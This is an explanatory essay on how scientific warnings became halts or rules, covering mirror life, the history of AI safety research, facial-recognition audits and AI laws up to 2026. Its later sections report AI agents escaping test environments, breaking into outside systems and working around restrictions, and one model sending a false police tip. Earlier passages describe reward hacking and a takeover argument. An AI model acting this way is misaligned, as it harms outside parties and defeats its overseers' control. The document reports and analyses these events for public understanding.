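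The warning about mirror life came, strictly speaking, from inside the field, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, although ecologists, immunologists and biosecurity specialists helped to write it. The authors asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to fund such work. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for medicine.

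### Meetings, funders and official statements

In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar, fifty years after the recombinant DNA conference there. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then joined the authors in a statement against creating mirror life. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. Larger meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies held a workshop, recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning, helped organise several of these discussions.

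Funders responded unevenly. According to The Biologist, several American funders now refuse to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, while UK Research and Innovation, EPSRC's parent body, has only added mirror life to its guidance on the misuse of research. Wellcome, a large British medical charity, names mirror life in its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*.

Official bodies mostly accepted the warning, though none of those cited here can forbid an experiment. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a science advice note from a roundtable in January 2025, distinguishes individual molecules from anything that can copy itself, so that rules on self-copying systems need not obstruct work on molecules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*. WHO said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly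 cause catastrophic harm and offered few benefits. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

By November 2026 nobody had made a mirror organism. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimated that making one could become possible in 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to recommend where to set the limits.

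### The dissenting scientists

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks hard limits on research are premature. Zhu (2025) points out in *Nature* that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone has reported. A cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-copying cell from its parts. Zhu also doubts that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system as fully as the warning suggests. Some sugars on bacterial surfaces vary in handedness more than proteins do, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than isolated mirror proteins.

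Zhu would wait until somebody builds an ordinary cell from its parts before deciding on rules. He expects a mirror cell to be so much harder to build that there would still be time to set them. The research organisation RAND disagrees. According to a summary of its July 2026 strategy in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, there are few reliable early signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

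Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues raised a second objection, from ecology, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026). They modelled how mirror organisms would compete with existing ones and concluded that mirror organisms were highly unlikely to become widespread, because they would find too little to eat. Some of the people behind the original warning replied in July 2026 in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues). They argued that many of the models assumed that mirror bacteria would die as fast as ordinary ones.

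A hypothetical example shows why escaping viruses and predators matters. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 100 per cent a day and die at the same rate, with viruses and predators causing nine-tenths of the deaths. Mirror bacteria, on their poorer diet, grow by only 30 per cent a day. They would soon vanish if they also died at 100 per cent a day, but if they escaped viruses and predators, they would die at only 10 per cent a day and their numbers would rise.

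Agashe and colleagues note that the study's own models allow an invasion when predators are included. Pla-Mauri and colleagues regard that as a special case that needs unusually strong predation or a damaged ecosystem, but Agashe and colleagues reply that such predation is normal in soils and surface waters. The models support the warning more than the study's conclusion suggests, but they can't show how a real mirror bacterium would fare, and nobody can test that directly without building one. Researchers can, however, test how immune systems react to mirror molecules, as the original authors suggested.

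### What each halt cost, and who could enforce it

| | SPICE | SCoPEx | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Campaign groups and the funder's reviewers | The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups | Biologists, including some who had pursued the goal |
| What researchers gave up | One outdoor test | The flights, then the whole project | A distant goal |
| Whose refusal was enough | The funder's | The launch site's or Harvard's | Nobody's alone |
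| Who could still go ahead | Anyone with other money | Anyone with another launch site | Any laboratory with enough skill and money |

A single refusal could stop either balloon test, but it could not prevent other tests. EPSRC could enforce its decision because it funded the researchers, which makes SPICE a clear case of a rule with a penalty. EPSRC had no such power over Stardust. Some American states have since gone further than any funder could. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releases meant to alter the weather or sunlight, and those laws bind companies as well as universities.

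The halt on mirror life needs far more people to cooperate than a halt to solar geoengineering would, yet it has met less resistance, probably because people had to give up so little. No company sold mirror bacteria and no patient depended on them. Chemists could continue making mirror molecules, and biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria could work on ordinary synthetic cells instead. A halt to solar geoengineering would now cost Stardust's investors $75 million, and supporters of the technology believe it would also deprive the world of a possible defence against warming.

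A limit would restrict more research the closer it came to current work. WHO reports that some scientists would prohibit building a mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, and he expects it to speed up the search for new drugs. This gives him a professional interest in where the limit is set, though he may still be right about the medical benefits. Agreement that nobody should build a complete mirror organism was easy to reach partly because it left open whether to prohibit mirror ribosomes.

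Funders may be able to enforce the halt for a while. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate that making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few laboratories could raise that much without a government or a very rich backer, so a few refusals would block most attempts. This protection will weaken as the techniques get cheaper, and it depends on every major scientific power taking part. RAND therefore recommends that the United States seek China's participation first.

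## AI to 2022: safety research and conference ethics rules

The biologists who warned about mirror life asked their colleagues not to build something that did not yet exist. The first people to warn about very capable AI also feared something that did not yet exist, but by 2015 they were mostly asking for research on how to build it safely. A second group of critics worried about AI systems that companies were already selling, which made more mistakes about some people than about others, helped police watch the public, and depended on poorly paid workers. The people worried about future AI won research money, while the critics of existing systems won changes to some products and, in 2020, a rule at one of the field's leading conferences.

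### The warning about losing control, 2000 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He first wanted to speed up AI's arrival, but soon came to think that a machine much smarter than people could destroy humanity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's leading safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan novel with drawing them into the field.

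Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, put the case in a form that academics could argue with. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine can be very good at achieving any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, and that a machine far more capable than people might succeed. His best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything within reach, including people, to make more. *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink stresses that such a machine would be indifferent to people, not evil.

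Like grey goo, this danger depended on a machine nobody had built, and many AI researchers treated it much as nanotechnologists had treated Drexler's warning. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, said in 2015 that he worried about it no more than about overpopulation on Mars. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe".

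Some developers agreed with the outsiders, however. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked on AI safety before becoming a critic of it. Torres said two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been involved in this movement and started the company because of its ideas about superintelligence. If so, the people who issued the warning also helped start the work they were warning about. Torres also thinks almost nobody would be discussing human-level AI today without the movement, which is harder to believe because computer scientists had been pursuing that goal since the 1950s.

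### Puerto Rico and the first grants, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, held a conference for about 80 people over a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The programme, in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included both outsiders and developers. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and Yudkowsky and Legg joined the panel. Nine of the eleven scientific organisers were AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had written the field's standard textbook, so their support gave the warning credibility, somewhat as Swiss Re's support had done for the warning about nanoparticles.

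Participants signed an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. The letter was easy to sign because hardly any researcher wants a system that doesn't do what its designer intends, and it did not call for anyone to stop work. Even so, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had to defend the agenda against the charge that it was "anti-AI" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

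In *2015*, a review of the year for the institute, Conn (2015) says that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. This is the organisers' own account, and people who accepted the invitation were probably more sympathetic than their colleagues.

Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Most of this came from Musk, but the foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the grants as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on the subject. Some teams studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. Others worked on explaining a system's decisions, on the economic effects of AI or on human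 control of weapons. One grant went to Yudkowsky's institute for work on superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy also had reservations. The Future of Life Institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for that reason. Few of the chosen projects dealt with deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

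On the five-stage scale, the warning about losing control had become a legitimate topic with funded research by mid-2015, fifteen years after Yudkowsky's institute opened. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico meeting a landmark. A second meeting, in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, but there was no penalty for breaking them. Musk paid for a smaller, $2 million round of grants in 2018, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Activities*. The subject still had no conference of its own in 2021, although *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that the main AI conferences regularly held workshops on it.

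By 2026, AI safety was a popular subject in universities. But Bostrom's institute had closed, and Yudkowsky's institute had moved from technical research to policy work and public campaigning.

### How "Concrete Problems" made the danger testable

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned the warning into research problems that a graduate student could work on. Its six authors were at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and some had close ties to the events of 2015. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had both been in Puerto Rico, Christiano held one of the new grants, and Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications.

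They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. This definition covers both a superintelligent machine and a faulty robot. They described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out other things that people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
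| Reward hacking | The measure of success has a loophole | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Proper checking costs too much to do often | It throws out a lost phone because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | It puts a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

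The vase example shows how researchers could study such a problem. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. The direct route takes 20 seconds and breaks a vase, while the route around it takes 30. The robot scores 8 points for the direct route and 7 for the longer one, so it breaks the vase. If the designer subtracts 5 points for a broken vase, the direct route scores only 3 and the robot goes around. But the designer would also have to think of everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

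A general penalty for changing the room would avoid the need for a list. But if the robot is penalised for every difference from the room's starting state, it has a reason to stop someone else from opening a window. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The open window would then appear in both versions, so the robot wouldn't be penalised for it. This doesn't always work either, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing such penalties in a simple simulated room and rearranging the obstacles each time, so that the robot couldn't succeed by memorising them.

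"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because its goal covers only moving a box. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault, since its goal leaves out everything except paperclips. The paper kept much of the reasoning behind Bostrom's warning but applied it to a smaller problem, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still work on the vase problem. Researchers could now run experiments, as toxicologists could with nanoparticles, whereas nobody could experiment on self-copying machines.

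In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which boats earned points by hitting targets. The program drove its boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. In 2017 DeepMind released eight small simulated worlds for testing safety problems, and two standard learning programs failed to solve them satisfactorily.

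The work on oversight had the largest effect on practice. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others trained a simulated figure to do a backflip. People picked the better of two short clips about 900 times, and the system learned what to aim for from their choices. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way, including ChatGPT in 2022. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that some of this research would be useful regardless of its value for safety. Companies adopted the method largely because it made chatbots more helpful, so its adoption is weak evidence that they were heeding a warning.

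### What the restatement left out

Amodei and colleagues largely set aside the danger that had prompted the warning. They wrote that discussing extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and hoped that work on ordinary systems would also help with more powerful ones. But a safeguard that works on a simple robot might fail on a system that understands it. They acknowledged, for example, that a capable enough system might recognise and avoid "trip wires", loopholes that a designer deliberately leaves open to catch a system that cheats. They listed privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse as separate topics, and did not ask whether anyone should build very powerful systems.

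Others thought the paper paid too little attention to how real accidents happen. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the driver who was supposed to step in was looking at a phone. This resembles the problem of safe exploration, since Uber was collecting data on public roads to improve its system. But US investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. A better learning method might have saved the woman without correcting this lack of oversight.

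A 2022 survey, described in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), added monitoring and effects on wider systems to the list. By 2026 the field covered many more topics but still had little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

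### Forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study the people involved in AI safety, and in 2024 they published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. A talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, summarises their argument that several overlapping movements had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. These included effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

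Newcomers often entered the field through student groups, career advisers and online forums. Ahmed told Overthink that many had studied computing, mathematics, philosophy or physics and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's. They posted research on the forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

Forecasts gave the community numbers to debate. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and humanity would die out or lose most of its potential. Like the 1957 estimates of reactor accidents, this figure was not based on a record of past cases. In 2022 the fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to lower its estimate to 7 per cent or raise it to 35 per cent. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the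 fund could award the prize. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries, according to Schukraft (2023).

Funding also attracted people who did not share the community's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors regarded Future Fund grants as ordinary research money and used them to take a semester off teaching. This may not matter for uptake, since a sceptic who accepts a grant can still produce useful results.

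The study explains how the warning spread but can't show whether it was correct. Like every academic discipline, AI safety trained newcomers, gave them a reading list and awarded prizes. It was unusual because a few like-minded donors provided so much of its money and outside reviewers checked so little of its work.

### Was the community too closed?

Transformer describes a small world in which funders, researchers and company employees often share offices, friends and homes. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Some language researchers complain that newcomers reinvent methods published years ago. Drexler thinks the field too readily assumes that any capable system will resemble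 an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive.

Defenders reply that journals are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The AI safety community also built its own institutions partly because most academics had ignored the subject. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition within it than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by AI. Speed is a good reason to publish online first but not to skip outside checks, since another laboratory can try to repeat many AI experiments within weeks.

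The critics also had trouble being heard. The editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the issue's papers too negative about the AI community.

People also dispute whether the advocates deserve credit for making the danger a mainstream concern. One sceptic in the online discussion *The AI people have been right a lot* pointed out that films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea familiar decades ago. Films may explain why the public recognised the danger, but they don't explain why 37 research projects received funding. The community remains well funded. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on the field since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder.

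### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that safety researchers don't usually talk as if their field covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include work on biased software, but the people who studied such harms mostly formed a separate community, and relations between the two groups worsened after 2022. Raji and Dobbe give examples of the second group's concerns, such as developers of facial recognition who compromise the privacy of millions of people by collecting their photographs, and who pay workers badly to label data that can include disturbing images.

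The second group's most influential early work was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It found that two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 80 per cent in one and 86 per cent in the other, so a system could score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned people. Joy Buolamwini, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

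The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, gives rounded figures of 12 per cent for darker-skinned men and 7 per cent for lighter-skinned women. An overall score would have hidden most of these differences. Microsoft's product, for example, misclassified 6 per cent of all the faces but 21 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

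Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

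All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and improved, and two of them had almost removed the gap. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that public naming made a difference and that the improvement was not industry-wide. But nobody had tested those two earlier, so they may also have been improving, from an even worse start. The second audit also reused the first audit's photographs, so the companies might have improved less on other faces. Still, this is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that a warning changed products, and it did so within about a year and without a law.

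A more accurate system can also be a more effective surveillance tool, a problem the audit could not address. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police forces. The protests probably explain the timing, but the companies' critics already had figures from the audits to cite. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's sex. In 2026 the European Union bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnap victims.

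### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They argued that such models used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check. They also warned that readers could mistake the models' fluent writing for understanding.

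In November Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She said she would leave at a later date unless the company met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Both complaints may have been fair, but they hardly explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, since authors can add missing references before publication. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The company's chief executive apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but in February 2021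 Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had broken its security rules. The paper appeared the following month.

When Gebru helped audit IBM and Face++, neither company could stop her from publishing. At Google she criticised a technology that mattered to her employer, which controlled her job and could block her papers. She founded an independent research institute in 2021. Companies still vet their employees' work. One former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

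### The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020

In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers should expect every paper to discuss the harm its results might do. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, adopted a version of this idea by requiring authors to add a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, covering its ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors who could foresee no such effects could say so.

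This was a written rule at a conference that could decide a young researcher's career, so it was much more likely to be noticed than the European nanotechnology code. But the organisers enforced it lightly. They reported that about 9 per cent of some 9,500 submissions had no statement and that most of the others had statements of only about 100 words.

Reviewers could separately flag a paper for ethical problems. Thirteen papers that might otherwise have been accepted went to ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that their authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The ethics rule was therefore enforced, though it affected very few papers, while a weak impact statement rarely had consequences for an author.

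Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements. Authors mentioned bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but some were much more specific than others about who might be affected and how. In 2022 Ashurst and colleagues collected and published the statements from all roughly 1,900 accepted papers. They concluded that a requirement like this needs clear guidance, better incentives and more open discussion of what counts as a good statement. Both groups studied only accepted papers, so they could not tell how the rule had affected the other four-fifths of submissions.

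Incentives were a particular problem because researchers were judging their own work and might fear that admitting a serious risk would hurt their chances of acceptance (Prunkl et al., 2021). Many also had no training in predicting social effects. Someone who proves a theorem about learning algorithms may have no idea who will use it, and can then only guess when writing a compulsory paragraph on social effects.

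In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. It included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, along with questions about reproducibility, data and the treatment of human subjects. Authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, or answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why. The change reduced the work for theorists and gave reviewers definite answers to check. NeurIPS also stopped asking authors to describe benefits, which they were likely to do anyway.

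The NeurIPS checklist addressed the problem of empty paragraphs better than that of incentives, because authors still decided whether their own work was harmful. Answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection, so the rule required an answer more than careful thought. NeurIPS still uses a checklist in 2026.

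## AI from 2023 to December 2026: company pledges, published frameworks and law

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians and newspapers were discussing whether people might lose control of AI. Over the next four years, developers published safety rules for themselves, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States turned some of those rules into legal duties. Even so, in the summer of 2026 AI systems escaped from company tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

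### The two letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter calling for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Unlike the institute's 2015 letter, this one called for people to stop work, and no company did so.

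The second letter was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, so the warning no longer came only from outsiders.

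The sentence did not assign anyone a duty. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had made a more specific proposal for an international body that could inspect AI systems, restrict their use and require audits, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They also thought that stopping development would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

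### From summit declarations to safety frameworks

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They named "unintended issues of control" among the risks of the most capable models but accepted no specific duties. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes the same month, and Japan followed in 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies that test models and have no regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million and the American one $10 million.

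At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more definite promise, though there was no penalty for breaking it. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 stating the level at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how many succeed. If, for example, 10 in 100 succeed without the model and 25 in 100 with it, the developer has to decide whether 15 extra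 successes are too many. Most frameworks describe that limit in words instead of giving a number.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. By late 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted twelve frameworks. Some changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra filters on questions about weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its framework required these measures.

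The vagueness of early frameworks was partly deliberate. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to a rough first version of a product that a company releases and then improves. Rigorous methods could take decades to develop, so Karnofsky suggests that critics look at whether companies are revising their frameworks often and settling the open questions. He had a personal interest in the matter because his wife is Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company himself.

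Companies can also weaken their frameworks by revising them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

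### Europe and three American states write laws

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code tells developers of the most capable models how to assess serious risks and report incidents. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

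In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, a co-author of "Concrete Problems" who now runs Anthropic, called the ban "too blunt" (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He wanted a national law requiring developers to disclose their safety plans, because companies might stop doing so voluntarily as models became more powerful. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and California and New York passed AI laws that year.

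| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Publish a framework and hold back models that are too risky | None |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
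| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish and follow a framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

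California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. The company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish its reasons for any major change. The fines are small for large AI developers. California's limit is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

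New York legislators voted for fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025. In *AI #148*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, called it a disappointment that would still help "on the margin". Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law of its kind in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

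The computing threshold may be a loophole. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California requires developers to publish a safety report with each release only for models above that threshold, so many of the year's releases may have been exempt. Anthropic had supported all three state laws. Its proposal for a federal law would set the threshold at 10²⁵, the same as Europe's, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

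### Tests that reached other people's computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating combined several security flaws to escape their test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission during tests, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS reported in *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* that some of the affected organisations had not noticed.

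On 9 October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

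The frameworks dealt mainly with what a model could do and whether it was safe to release. These incidents happened during testing and internal use, so they could have occurred even at a company that followed its release rules. The failures were also fairly ordinary. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

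The US Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation on 30 September, and CBS News reported in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the investigation covers how the companies contained their agents and what they told the public. One allegation is that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. Existing law lets the commission act against deceptive business practices, so a safety promise on a company's website could become evidence against the company.

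### How a company can follow its rules and still fail

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are repeating a pattern that preceded earlier disasters. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation gets used to breaking its own safety standards when nothing bad happens. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Managers took each safe return as further proof that the damage was acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was dangerous, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe.

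Barkett and colleagues also discuss Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. AI developers similarly write their own frameworks, run the tests and decide whether their models have passed. Commercial pressure discourages caution, and safety researchers' findings may not reach the managers who set release dates.

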